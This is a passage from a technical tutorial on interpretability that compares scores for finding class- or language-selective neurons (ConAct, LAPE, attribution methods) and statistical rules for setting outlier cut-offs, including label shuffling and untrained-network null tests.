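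The standardised difference, d, measures how well an observer can tell from a single neuron's activation whether a picture belongs to class A. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, and both groups of activations are normally distributed with the same spread, the best threshold gives the right answer with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 99.4% for neuron 1 but only 65% for neuron 2, whose margin of 1.5 is small relative to its noise.

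The formula can mislead when "the rest" is a mixture of classes. Neuron 3's score of 4 suggests 98% accuracy, but its activation doesn't separate A from B at all. If the other pictures come equally from B, C and D, a threshold of 3 gives about 83% accuracy. Pooling all the pictures outside A into one group before computing the standard deviation helps, because the gap between B and the other two classes then counts as spread. With the same number of pictures in each class, neuron 3's score falls from 4 to 1.5.

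The selectivity index measures the preference as a proportion of the neuron's activity. Any neuron that is silent outside class A gets the maximum of 1, even if its mean on A is only 0.001. Neuron 1 separates A from the other classes almost perfectly but gets 0.05 because its activation is high for every class.

Margins reward a neuron for preferring one class to every other class. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a margin score named Contrastive Activation Margin, or ConAct. They wanted neurons specific to each of 25 cultures in models that answer questions about pictures. ConAct replaces the class mean with the firing probability P, the share of text and image tokens on which the neuron's activation is positive:

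ConAct(A) = P_A − (largest P among the other classes), if A is the neuron's top class.

For every other class, the neuron gets no score, so ConAct never assigns it to two cultures.

The main alternative in their comparison was the mean activation difference, |P_A − P̄|, where P̄ is the average over all classes, including A. With k classes, P_A − P̄ is always (k − 1)/k times the gap between P_A and the average of the other classes, so the score ranks neurons in the same order as the size of that gap. Because the score ignores the sign, it favours deviations in either direction, as *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) points out. A neuron that fires for every emotion except sadness could rank first for sadness, yet setting it to zero on sad recordings would do very little because it is already nearly inactive on them.

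Zhao, Choenni and colleagues argue for the margin because a large deviation from the mean may reflect a neuron's high variability rather than specialisation. In two of their three models, about 12% and 10% of neurons had a standard deviation across cultures larger than their mean across cultures. But specialisation also produces variation across cultures, which weakens the argument. For example, a neuron that fires for only one of 25 cultures has a standard deviation 4.9 times its mean. A margin does exclude neurons such as neuron 3, which respond equally to two classes. Neither score accounts for variation in activations within a class.

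A margin also works badly for classes that closely resemble each other. If a dataset includes two similar dog breeds, a neuron that detects features common to both gets almost no margin for either, however much the network relies on it. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues also pooled some groups, such as all the Indian language communities in their data, and treated each pool as one culture. Pooling restores the margin of a neuron common to the whole group, but the score then measures relevance to the group rather than to each class within it.

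### Neurons that are large on every input

Neuron 1 has the highest raw mean for every class, like neuron D in the earlier table of class means. A neuron's class mean is the sum of a baseline, its average over all classes, and a shift specific to that class. Neuron 1 has a baseline of 9.25 and a shift of 0.75 for class A. When baselines vary across neurons much more than shifts do, sorting by raw mean amounts to sorting by baseline, so every class gets nearly the same list. Subtracting the mean of the other classes removes the baseline exactly.

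Scoring neurons by how often they fire for a class can also select neurons that aren't specific to that class. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, selected the 0.5% of neurons that fired most often for each emotion in speech. Switching them off in the model Audio Flamingo 3 lowered accuracy by 34.6 percentage points on the emotion they were selected for and by 35.3 points on the other emotions, so the model needs these neurons for the whole task. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses a seemingly stricter rule as a baseline, keeping a neuron for a language if it is active throughout every sentence in that language. This also gave large lists that overlapped across languages, because a neuron that is always active meets the criterion for every language.

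### Frequency scores

A few huge activations can dominate a neuron's mean activation, but not its firing probability. Multiplying the neuron's activations by a positive constant also leaves the firing probability unchanged. However, an activation of 0.01 counts the same as one of 10 in the firing probability.

The best-known score of this kind, language activation probability entropy or LAPE, comes from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They wanted to find neurons that serve one or two languages in a multilingual model. They proceeded as follows:

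1. Run about 100 million tokens of each language through the model and record each neuron's firing probability P_k for each language k.
2. Divide each probability by the sum over languages, giving shares p_k that add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k. It is zero if the neuron fires for only one language and reaches its maximum if the neuron fires equally often for all of them.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, subject to a floor on activity. A neuron counts as specific to a language only if its firing probability there exceeds the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities, which was 0.515 in the largest model they studied, LLaMA-2 70B.

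The floor is necessary because step 2 discards the overall firing rate. A neuron that fires on one French token in a million and on nothing else has an entropy of zero. Without a floor, the list could fill up with neurons that almost never fire.

For the four invented neurons, the firing probabilities follow from the means and standard deviations if activations are normally distributed and can be negative:

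| Neuron | P for A | P for B | P for C | P for D | Entropy | ConAct for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.386 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.374 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.330 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.332 | 0.50 |

Neuron 1 now looks useless because it is always positive, so its reliable rise from 9 to 10 doesn't register. Neuron 4 is practically silent outside class A, but tiny fluctuations around zero make it count as firing half the time. Neuron 3 can't distinguish A from B, yet it has slightly lower entropy than neuron 4. Entropy measures how concentrated a neuron's firing is, regardless of which classes it is concentrated on. ConAct puts neuron 4 clearly ahead.

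It is therefore normal for LAPE to select neurons that several languages share. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron still counts as specific to each language that shares it if its entropy is low enough. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of their Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, perhaps because the two languages share some characters. Being silent for just one language, however, barely lowers a neuron's entropy. With seven languages, a neuron that fires equally for six of them and never for the seventh has an entropy of log 6 = 1.79, close to the maximum of log 7 = 1.95. The mean activation difference would rank the same neuron near the top for the seventh language.

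The activity floor and the percentage kept also affect which neurons are selected. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes LAPE as "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". The activity floors in that paper were 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Researchers use the name LAPE for more than one procedure. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues needed a list of fixed length for each culture, so they first formed a pool of low-entropy neurons and then took the ones that fired most often for each culture. Each of the 25 lists contained 1% of the model's neurons, but the pool contained at most 5%, so the average neuron in the pool must have appeared on at least five lists. This overlap may be one reason their ablations found the lists hardly specific to any culture, in which case that result would be weak evidence about the original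 method.

Another way to use firing is to treat the neuron as a detector that fires when its activation exceeds a threshold. Its score is the intersection over union, which is the number of class inputs on which it fires divided by the number of inputs that belong to the class, make it fire, or both. This score can also be high for neurons that are always active. If the class makes up half the data, a neuron that is always above the threshold scores 0.5, whereas one that fires on 40% of the class and on no other inputs scores 0.4.

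F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, gives the same ranking as intersection over union, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tests F1 on the units of sparse autoencoders. On small synthetic problems, taking the units with the highest F1 came close to the best result of an exhaustive search but needed more units. Recall alone would be a poor choice, since a unit that is always active has perfect recall for every concept.

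### A tail score that needs no labels

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, start from a worry about descriptions of single neurons. Researchers usually look at the inputs with the highest activation, but these may be only slightly above the neuron's average level, and the neuron may have no clear function. Their method, SIEVE, first computes

99th percentile of the neuron's activations / median of its activations

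over a large set of images, and keeps only neurons whose ratio exceeds a threshold. It uses no class labels. A high ratio means that the neuron responds strongly to a few inputs and weakly to most.

If each class supplies a quarter of the pictures, the ratio is about 27 for neuron 4, 6.8 for neuron 2, 2.7 for neuron 3 and 1.1 for neuron 1. However, noise alone can also produce a high ratio. A neuron whose activation has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 in every class gets a ratio of about 10, although it carries no information about the class. The ratio also becomes unstable as the median approaches zero, and a ReLU neuron that is inactive on most inputs has a median of exactly zero.

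Class size also matters. Ji and colleagues use the ImageNet validation set, which has 1,000 classes of equal size, so a neuron that responds to exactly one class is active on only 0.1% of the images. Its 99th percentile therefore falls among images it doesn't respond to, and the ratio can miss the neuron completely.

In SIEVE, the ratio only selects candidate neurons. Ji and colleagues then group each neuron's top images, propose concepts for each group and generate new images of those concepts to see whether the neuron responds. In the image classifier ResNet-50, neurons responded to 86% of images generated from SIEVE's concepts, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. This result supports the procedure as a whole, but the comparison did not test the ratio by itself.

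### Attribution scores

All the scores above use only activations, and a neuron can have a large activation that later layers ignore. Attribution scores also take account of how the class score f responds to the neuron. The simplest is activation times gradient:

a_i · ∂f/∂a_i

Here a_i is the neuron's activation, and the gradient is the rate at which f changes with it. Their product estimates how much f would fall if a_i went to zero. Unlike the difference of means, the product doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU neuron, since multiplying the activation by 100 divides the gradient by 100.

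*LINe* (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) uses this product to detect unfamiliar inputs. For each neuron in the layer just before the output, it computes |a_i · ∂f/∂a_i| on every training image of a class and averages the results. It then keeps the k neurons with the highest averages. When the network assigns a new image to that class, LINe masks all the other neurons and recomputes the output. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, with the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, LINe misclassified 35.7% of unfamiliar images as familiar, compared with 49.7% for DICE, an earlier method. LINe also clips large activations and removes weights, so the neuron scores account for only part of the improvement.

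Ahn and colleagues describe their score as a Shapley value, which is a quantity from game theory. A true Shapley value considers adding the neuron to every possible set of other neurons:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain neuron i, N is the number of neurons, and f(S) is the class score with only the neurons in S switched on. The weights make φ_i the average change in f when neuron i is switched on, if the neurons are switched on one by one in random order. With 512 neurons, the sum has 2⁵¹¹ terms, which is too many to compute directly.

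Two other attribution methods are common. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline activation vector a′, often all zeros, to the actual one:

(a_i − a′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(a′ + t(a − a′))/∂a_i dt

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score at the output and passes it back layer by layer. In its basic form, a neuron j in the later layer distributes its relevance R_j in proportion to what each earlier neuron contributed to it:

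R_i = Σ_j [ a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj ] · R_j

These methods differ most when neurons duplicate one another. Take a class score f = min(1, a₁ + a₂) with both activations equal to 1, so that either neuron alone is enough to bring the score to its maximum. The gradient is zero, so activation times gradient gives both neurons 0. Ablating either one alone also changes nothing. The Shapley value is ½ for each, because the neuron switched on first raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also gives ½ each, since the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Such duplicates occur in real models. Shilov and colleagues found six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that also had almost no effect when ablated one at a time.

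The scoring methods agree in the layer just before the output if f is the class's score before the softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities). That score is a plain sum, f = Σ w_i a_i + bias, so removing neuron i lowers it by w_i a_i, whichever other neurons are on. Activation times gradient, the Shapley value and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all equal w_i a_i, and so does relevance propagation if the bias is zero. LINe works in this layer, so its shortcut may introduce no error there, but the same shortcut could miss important neurons in earlier layers.

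LINe takes absolute values, so a neuron that strongly lowers the score for class A ranks as high as one that strongly raises it. Signed values are more informative for explaining why the network chose A.

Attribution also doesn't necessarily exclude neurons that are large on every picture. If neuron 1 has a weight of 1 to every class, it adds about 10 to every class score on pictures of A and about 9 on other pictures, so it never affects which class scores highest. Attributing the difference between two class scores removes this contribution, because the weights cancel. The result then depends on the choice of comparison class, as it does with contrast scores.

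### Layer, token position and comparison classes

The same formula can select different neurons in the same model depending on which tokens' activations it uses. Language models process text token by token, so a score has to use one token or combine several. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) looked for emotion neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. The model had to name which of four emotions a photographed scene evoked. When Zhou recorded activations at the first token of the answer, a linear classifier could read the emotion from the first layer with 66.1% accuracy, where chance is 25%. At the last token of the prompt, accuracy for the same layer was exactly at chance. The answer token already encodes the model's choice, so neurons selected there could just be responding to the word "fear".

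Most rankings pool neurons from the whole network, so the selected neurons can cluster in a few layers. Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons mainly at the bottom and top of LLaMA-2 70B, with about 7,000 in the second layer but only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to newer models and 21 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons clustered in layers 17 to 28, with little activity in early layers. The two studies used different models and languages, so the results don't show which difference explains the shift. A search limited to late layers would suit Llama-3.1 but would have missed the largest group in LLaMA-2.

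Studies can record different quantities even within the same layer. In many recent language models, each neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate and a second factor. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman recorded only the gate, while Zhou recorded the product. A gate can be positive on every token while the second factor keeps the product near zero. The gate can also be slightly negative rather than zero, so a neuron that doesn't "fire" may still affect the next layer.

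The choice of comparison classes affects a neuron's score most directly. Removing class B from the invented dataset raises neuron 3's margin for A from 0 to 6, which moves it from last place to first. Zhou compared each emotion with neutral scenes, so a neuron that responds to all unpleasant pictures would score equally well for fear and sadness. Comparing fear with sadness would exclude that neuron, but might also exclude neurons that matter for both emotions.

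The scores also depend on which inputs represent each class. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly, to reduce noise from failures. This leaves few questions for cultures on which the model performs poorly, and those are probably the easier ones.

Neurons can also respond to parts of the input that have nothing to do with the class. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simple type of two-layer ReLU network learns background features along with the relevant ones, even when the background is independent of the label. This happens because individual neurons activate more for one class than for another. A difference of means could easily miss this contamination, since an unrelated background adds roughly the same amount to every class mean. The background would also increase the spread within each class, which lowers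 the standardised difference but not the raw one.

### How far the rankings agree

The choice of score matters less if different scores find the same neurons. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) made the first thorough comparison for language models, using BERT and two similar models with 768 neurons per layer. They looked for neurons linked to grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs. Classifier accuracy was a poor measure of a method's quality, because 100 random neurons already gave 92% in BERT, compared with 95% to 98% for selected ones. They therefore rated each method by how well its chosen neurons matched those chosen by the other methods.

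Two of the methods, the difference of means and intersection over union, score neurons directly from their activations. The other four fit a model that predicts the category from all the neurons, then rank neurons by their role in the model. Lasso, ridge and elastic net each fit a linear classifier but penalise its weights differently, with elastic net combining the other two penalties. The fourth method models activations as a joint normal distribution.

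Fan and colleagues compared the top 10 to 50 neurons from each method. The difference of means and elastic net shared up to 66% of them, elastic net and lasso up to 64%, and the difference of means and lasso up to 55%. Ridge shared at most 29% with the other two linear classifiers, and the two activation-based methods shared at most 30% with each other. Random lists overlapped by less than 3%.

They also combined the rankings into a consensus list, giving more points to neurons near the top of a ranking, and measured each method's overlap with it. For grammatical categories in BERT, the averages were:

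| Method | Overlap with the consensus |
| --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.473 |
| Intersection over union | 0.365 |
| Ridge | 0.362 |
| Joint normal distribution | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 |

The difference of means came first in eight of the nine combinations of model and layer. The study's most useful result is that such a simple formula did so well. The abstract's claim that ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons holds only for the closest pairs of methods.

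Fan and colleagues acknowledge that voting also has a basic weakness, because methods that resemble each other can outvote a better one. Elastic net and lasso, for example, are closely related, so they tend to select the same neurons. All six methods also rely on associations between activations and categories, so they could agree on neurons that the model never uses.

More recently, Zhou found much less agreement between four scores for each emotion: the standardised difference from neutral scenes, the deviation from the overall mean, how often the neuron was among the top 1% in its layer, and an entropy score based on the whole distribution of activations. The overlap between any two scores' lists, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was between 0.000 and 0.030. For two lists of 256 neurons, 0.030 means about 15 in common. Zhou's model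 has 18,944 neurons in each of its 28 layers, so the lists could differ in far more ways than lists drawn from one layer of BERT.

Zhou combined the four rankings into a consensus and tested its stability. When he randomly resampled the images from the same set, the new fear list overlapped with the original by 0.59 on average. Lists from five separate parts of the data overlapped by only 0.20. A consensus can therefore look fairly reproducible when one set of images is resampled, but change a lot when the images are different.

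Attribution methods seem to agree better, at least about which neurons are unimportant. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) combines relevance propagation and integrated gradients to find the 30% of neurons that a language model needs least. Of the neurons on the combined list, 65.9% were in the bottom 30% of both methods. This means that at least 19.8% of all neurons were in both bottom groups, compared with the 9% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The number of examples also mattered. For an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the study used relevance propagation to list the least relevant 10% of neurons, and compared lists made from fewer examples with one made from 128. The overlap was 0.51 with 8 examples and 0.81 with 64. Agreement about the bottom of a ranking doesn't guarantee agreement about the few neurons at the top, which matter most for outlier selection.

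### Matching the score to the question

Because the rankings can differ so much, researchers should choose a score that suits the claim they want to make about the neurons.

| Question about the neuron | Score to prefer | What to check first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could an observer recognise the class from this neuron? | Standardised difference | Whether the comparison group mixes very different classes |
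| Does it prefer this class to every other class? | Margin, with means in standard deviations, or ConAct | Whether the class has a near-duplicate in the dataset |
| Is most of its activity confined to this class? | Selectivity index | Whether activations can be negative, and whether the neuron is active enough to matter |
| Does it serve a small group of classes? | LAPE | The activity floor and the number of classes |
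| Does it respond strongly to anything in particular, when there are no labels? | 99th percentile over median | How common the inputs of interest are |
| How much does it contribute to the class score? | Activation times gradient just before the output; integrated gradients or an estimated Shapley value in earlier layers | The baseline, and whether other class scores rise too |

The raw difference of means is a reasonable first score to try, given how well it did in the comparison by Fan and colleagues, but only where neurons have similar scales. ConAct has become a common choice for language and audio models. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) uses it by default because the neurons it selected had stronger effects under intervention than those selected by three other activation-based scores. Attribution comes closest to measuring whether the network uses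 a neuron, but attribution scores computed from gradients only predict the effect of an intervention without testing it.

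## Setting the cut-off for an outlier

A ranking of neurons has no natural cut-off, so outlier selection needs a rule for where to stop. The usual rules come from statistics, where people use them to spot odd measurements in a sample. When applied to thousands of neurons, some of these rules nearly always select neurons, even if none has any link to the class. Other rules miss neurons with an obvious link.

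### Comparing neurons and comparing classes

In the table of class means, a neuron can stand out in a column, where it is compared with other neurons for the same class, or in its own row, where its mean for one class is compared with its means for the others. Papers often use "outlier" for both, although a neuron can be one without being the other. Neuron D, whose activation is close to 1,000 on every picture, is extreme in every column, but its means are nearly the same for all classes. A neuron with a mean of 0.002 for kitchens and 0 for all other scenes is extreme in its row but doesn't stand out in the kitchen column.

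Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, measure the two separately. They studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using the records of emergency patients. Their concepts were diagnostic codes, such as the one for transport accidents. For each neuron and code they computed the mutual information, which measures how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has the code. They then defined two scores:

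- Surprisal compares neurons. It is −log p, where p is the share of neurons whose mutual information with the code is at least as high.
- Selectivity compares codes. It is the neuron's surprisal for one code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes.

In one task, one of the 2,304 neurons had the highest mutual information with the code for transport accidents, but its selectivity for that code was only 0.30.

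Many selections use both comparisons. A contrast score, such as the difference of means, compares classes along the row, and the cut-off then compares these scores down a column.

### What the usual rules return when there is nothing to find

Four rules are common:

- Mean plus k standard deviations: keep the neurons whose score exceeds the mean score by k standard deviations, usually 2 or 3.
- Median plus k scaled median absolute deviations: do the same with the median as the centre and 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation as the spread. The factor makes the spread equal to the standard deviation when scores follow a normal distribution.
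- Tukey's fences: keep the neurons that score above the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the first and third quartiles). A stricter version uses 3 times.
- Fixed percentile: keep the top r% of neurons.

These rules work on any score, including scores computed from a channel's weights instead of its activations.

If none of the 4,096 neurons in a layer is linked to the class, the scores are pure noise, and the number of neurons each rule selects depends on the shape of that noise. The table compares a normal distribution with a double exponential one, which has heavier tails.

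| Rule | Neurons selected, normal noise | Neurons selected, double exponential noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 93 | 121 |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 5.5 | 29 |
| Median + 3 scaled median absolute deviations | 5.5 | 94 |
| Tukey's fence, 1.5 times | 14 | 128 |
| Tukey's fence, 3 times | 0.005 | 16 |
| Mean + 4.2 standard deviations | 0.05 | 5 |
| Top 1% | 41 | 41 |

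Suppose the scores of 4,096 neurons for each class are independent, normally distributed noise. Each score has a 0.135% chance of being more than three standard deviations above the mean, so a three-standard-deviation cut-off would select an average of 5.5 neurons per class and select none for only about one class in 250. In a network with 1,000 classes, it would select about 5,500 neuron-class pairs, all of them false. The highest of the 4,096 scores is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, which can seem significant if the number of neurons is ignored.

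The cut-off of 4.2 comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. Here 5% divided by 4,096 is 0.0012%, which is the probability that a normally distributed score exceeds its mean by more than about 4.2 standard deviations. The chance of any false selection for one class is then at most 5%. Covering 1,000 classes at once would require a cut-off of about 5.6.

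This guarantee fails when the distribution has heavy tails. The Bonferroni cut-off then lets through about five noise neurons instead of 0.05. The median rule and Tukey's fences also do badly, because they set the cut-off from the spread in the middle of the distribution, which doesn't show how heavy the tails are.

In practice, scores can have long tails. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) examines how the units of a sparse autoencoder respond to 5,000 pictures of cats. Of the 5,768 units active on at least one picture, only a small subset had a high average activation. The paper suggests that these units probably stand for core features of cats, such as pointy ears. The long tail is weak evidence for that, since any heavy-tailed distribution contains a few very large values. A few units were active on all 5,000 pictures, and the paper notes that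 some of the most frequently active units are universal rather than specific to one class.

### When extreme scores hide other neurons

The mean and the standard deviation both depend on the outliers the rule is supposed to find, so a few extreme scores can hide other outliers, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, of which 500 have noise scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, ten score 6, and two score 100. The two largest scores raise the standard deviation to 6.4, which puts the three-standard-deviation cut-off at 19.6, and the rule misses the ten neurons that score 6. Without the two largest scores, the cut-off would be 4.0 and the rule would select all ten. The median rule's cut-off is about 3.1 with all 512 neurons included, which selects all 12 strong neurons and, on average, half a noise neuron.

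Neurons with equal scores can mask each other too. In any set of numbers, at most 10% can be three or more standard deviations above the mean. If 60 of the 512 neurons respond strongly and equally to a class, they make up 11.7% of the layer, and none of them can pass the cut-off. Using the rule therefore means assuming that few neurons carry the class, when the selection should test whether that is true.

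The median rule works until strong neurons make up nearly half of the layer, but it fails when many scores are identical. If more than half of the neurons in a ReLU layer are silent and score exactly zero, the median and the median absolute deviation are both zero. The rule then selects every neuron with a positive score, however small.

The limit is stricter for comparisons along a row because a row has fewer values. Among n numbers, the largest possible z-score (the distance from the mean in sample standard deviations) is (n − 1)/√n. For ten classes, this is 9/√10, or about 2.85. Suppose a neuron's ten class means are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 50. The last is clearly an outlier, but its z-score is only 2.85, and replacing 50 with 5,000 would hardly change it. A three-standard-deviation rule needs at least 11 classes, so it can never select a class in a ten-class dataset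 such as the usual one of handwritten digits.

The median rule puts the mean of 50 about 330 scaled median absolute deviations from the centre. But with only ten values, the median absolute deviation is a noisy estimate, so the rule also selects ordinary neurons by chance.

### Quotas

A fixed percentile avoids all these problems in one sense, because it always selects the same number of neurons. LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 352,256 neurons. Keeping the top 1% selects about 3,523 of them, whether the class is French, legal text or a random half of the data.

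A percentile also doesn't transfer between kinds of units. LAPE's activity floor, the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities, is about 0.5 in LLaMA-2 70B. For sparse autoencoder features, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* finds that the same percentile is 0.0007, which excludes almost nothing. The study instead uses fixed thresholds. A feature must be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts of one language, and its firing probability in every other language must be below half of its highest. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features passed, whereas a 1% quota would have kept about 20,000. The 98% and one-half thresholds are still conventions, but the number of features that pass now depends on the model and could have been zero.

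Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, chain several quotas together. They wanted to know which visual properties activate neurons when a classifier of crops, weeds or flowers sees only a small patch of a photograph, usually background. In each of 12 layers from four networks, they selected neurons in three stages:

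1. Drop the 25% of neurons whose activations vary least.
2. Of the rest, keep the 100 whose activations correlate most strongly, positively or negatively, with the network's confidence in its prediction.
3. Of these, keep the 50 whose activations vary most.

The procedure always selects 50 neurons, which is 20% of the narrowest layer and 2.4% of the widest. In the narrowest layer, stage 2 keeps 100 of the 192 neurons left after stage 1, so even a below-average correlation can be enough. In the widest, it keeps 100 of 1,536. If the correlations there were pure noise measured on 1,000 images, those 100 neurons would all have correlations beyond about ±0.06, and the procedure would still select 50 of them. Stage 3 also uses raw variance, which depends on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU neuron.

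Dalal and colleagues were more careful with the next step. They used 70% of the images to select neurons and describe what activates them, and tested the descriptions on the other 30%. A description passed if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on matching images (p < 0.05) and the difference was at least medium in size. Of 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a visual property, 13,164 passed. They mention no correction for multiple tests, and about 2,400 pairs would reach p < 0.05 by chance if no neuron had any link to its property. But their results by dataset add up to 22,332 significant pairs, so chance could account for at most about 11% of them. The size requirement then removed 41% of the significant pairs.

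Most of the links are therefore probably real, but this doesn't validate the choice of neurons. Dalal and colleagues didn't run the same tests on the neurons that their filters removed, so 50 neurons picked at random from each layer might have done as well.

### Shuffling the labels

To justify a cut-off, a researcher needs the null distribution, meaning the scores that would occur if no neuron had any link to the class. Shuffling the class labels provides it without assuming a normal distribution:

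1. Compute every neuron's score for the class.
2. Shuffle the labels among the inputs, recompute all the scores and record the highest one in the layer.
3. Repeat step 2 about 1,000 times. The cut-off is the value that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below.

If no neuron is linked to the class, the highest real score exceeds this cut-off only 5% of the time, so the list is usually empty. Shuffling doesn't change the activations, so the null distribution reflects their heavy tails and the correlations between neurons. Recording the maximum also saves computation. Testing each of 4,096 neurons separately with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 81,919 shuffles, because the smallest p-value that B shuffles can give is 1/(B + 1).

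The scores must be on a common scale, or the neuron with the largest raw activations will determine the cut-off for all the others. The shuffle must also move whole independent inputs. The tokens of one text or the recordings of one speaker resemble each other, so shuffling them individually makes the null distribution too narrow and lets too many neurons pass the cut-off.

In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) used this kind of test on a newer version of TabPFN, with 24 layers of 192 neurons. They shuffled diagnostic codes between patients but kept each patient's codes together, which preserves the correlations between codes. They used the maximum statistic to correct for the number of neurons and codes. They tested both the mutual information and its selectivity, the share of a neuron's total mutual information that belongs to one code. Fewer than 1% of the 4,608 neurons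 (at most 46) had a significant link. A 1% quota would have returned 46 neurons even from shuffled data.

In their paper on grandmother cells, Knauer and Rodner derived the null distribution mathematically, assuming that mutual information scores are independent across neurons and that surprisals are independent across codes. Under these assumptions, the p-value of a surprisal is the share of neurons that score at least as high, and the p-value of a selectivity s is (1 − s)^(C−1), where C is the number of codes. They multiplied the smaller p-value by 2NC, where N is the number of neurons, to correct for the number of tests.

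Surprisal therefore cannot reach significance. Its smallest possible p-value is 1/N, for the top-ranked neuron, and multiplying that by 2NC gives 2C, which is greater than 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the outcome. The best pair was significant in two of their four prediction tasks, with selectivities of 0.73 and 0.62. They describe significant neurons as both salient and selective, but because the test uses the smaller p-value, a significant result supports only at least one of the two properties. Showing both would require the larger p-value.

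They also warn that their assumptions ignore scarce data and relationships between codes. The two significant pairs involved congenital malformations and transport accidents. Neither code appeared among the best pairs in the later study, which dropped codes with fewer than 100 cases and shuffled the labels. Rare codes may have distorted the earlier result, but the model version and the scores also changed, so the comparison can't confirm this.

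### Real associations in untrained networks

A shuffled-label test guards against chance associations, but a neuron can have a real association with a class that has nothing to do with what the network learned. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) gives an example from work by Nasr and colleagues, who had reported that a network trained to recognise objects spontaneously developed neurons for number. Nasr and colleagues showed the network 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots, in three visual styles. They counted a unit as number-selective if its activation differed with the number of dots at p < 0.01 but showed no such effect of style or of the interaction between number and style. Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) passed.

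Zhang and Wu applied the same rule to the same architecture with random weights, and 12.8% of the units passed. When they showed the trained network more pictures, the share of its units that passed fell to about 2% with 20 pictures per combination of number and style, and to zero with 80. To check that the rule can find number-selective units where they exist, they also trained a network to count dots. In that network, 68.4% of the units passed, and about 60% still did with 100 pictures per combination.

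Zhang and Wu attribute the original finding to the small number of pictures. This can't be the whole explanation, because a test at p < 0.01 has a false positive rate of about 1% with any number of pictures, and 1% of the units is only 376. Many units probably respond to something that varies with number, such as the total area of the dots. These units pass when there are few pictures, because the test often misses the effect of style, and drop out when there are enough pictures to detect it. Shuffling the number labels would not have exposed the problem, because the units' responses do differ with number.

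An untrained network is thus a second kind of null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using such networks routinely. Its title refers to a brain-scan study that found apparent social emotions in a dead fish. In its test of a randomly initialised BERT on 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of the activations correlate with whether a review is positive when no correction is made for multiple tests. According to the paper, a correction should remove these results, but it is harder to deal with effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than in a random network.

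A researcher can run the whole selection on B networks with random weights and count how many give a result at least as strong as the trained network's. If b of them do, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), so 19 random networks are enough to reach 5% if none of them do. Neuron 12 in a random network doesn't correspond to neuron 12 in the trained one, so the comparison has to use a property of the whole layer, such as its highest score or the number of neurons above a cut-off.

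*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists more specific nulls, including randomly rotated layers and networks with only one block of layers reset. Rotation is especially useful here because it tests the assumption that classes line up with neuron axes. If a rotated layer gives as many outliers for a class as the original, then that class lines up with the neuron axes no better than with random ones.

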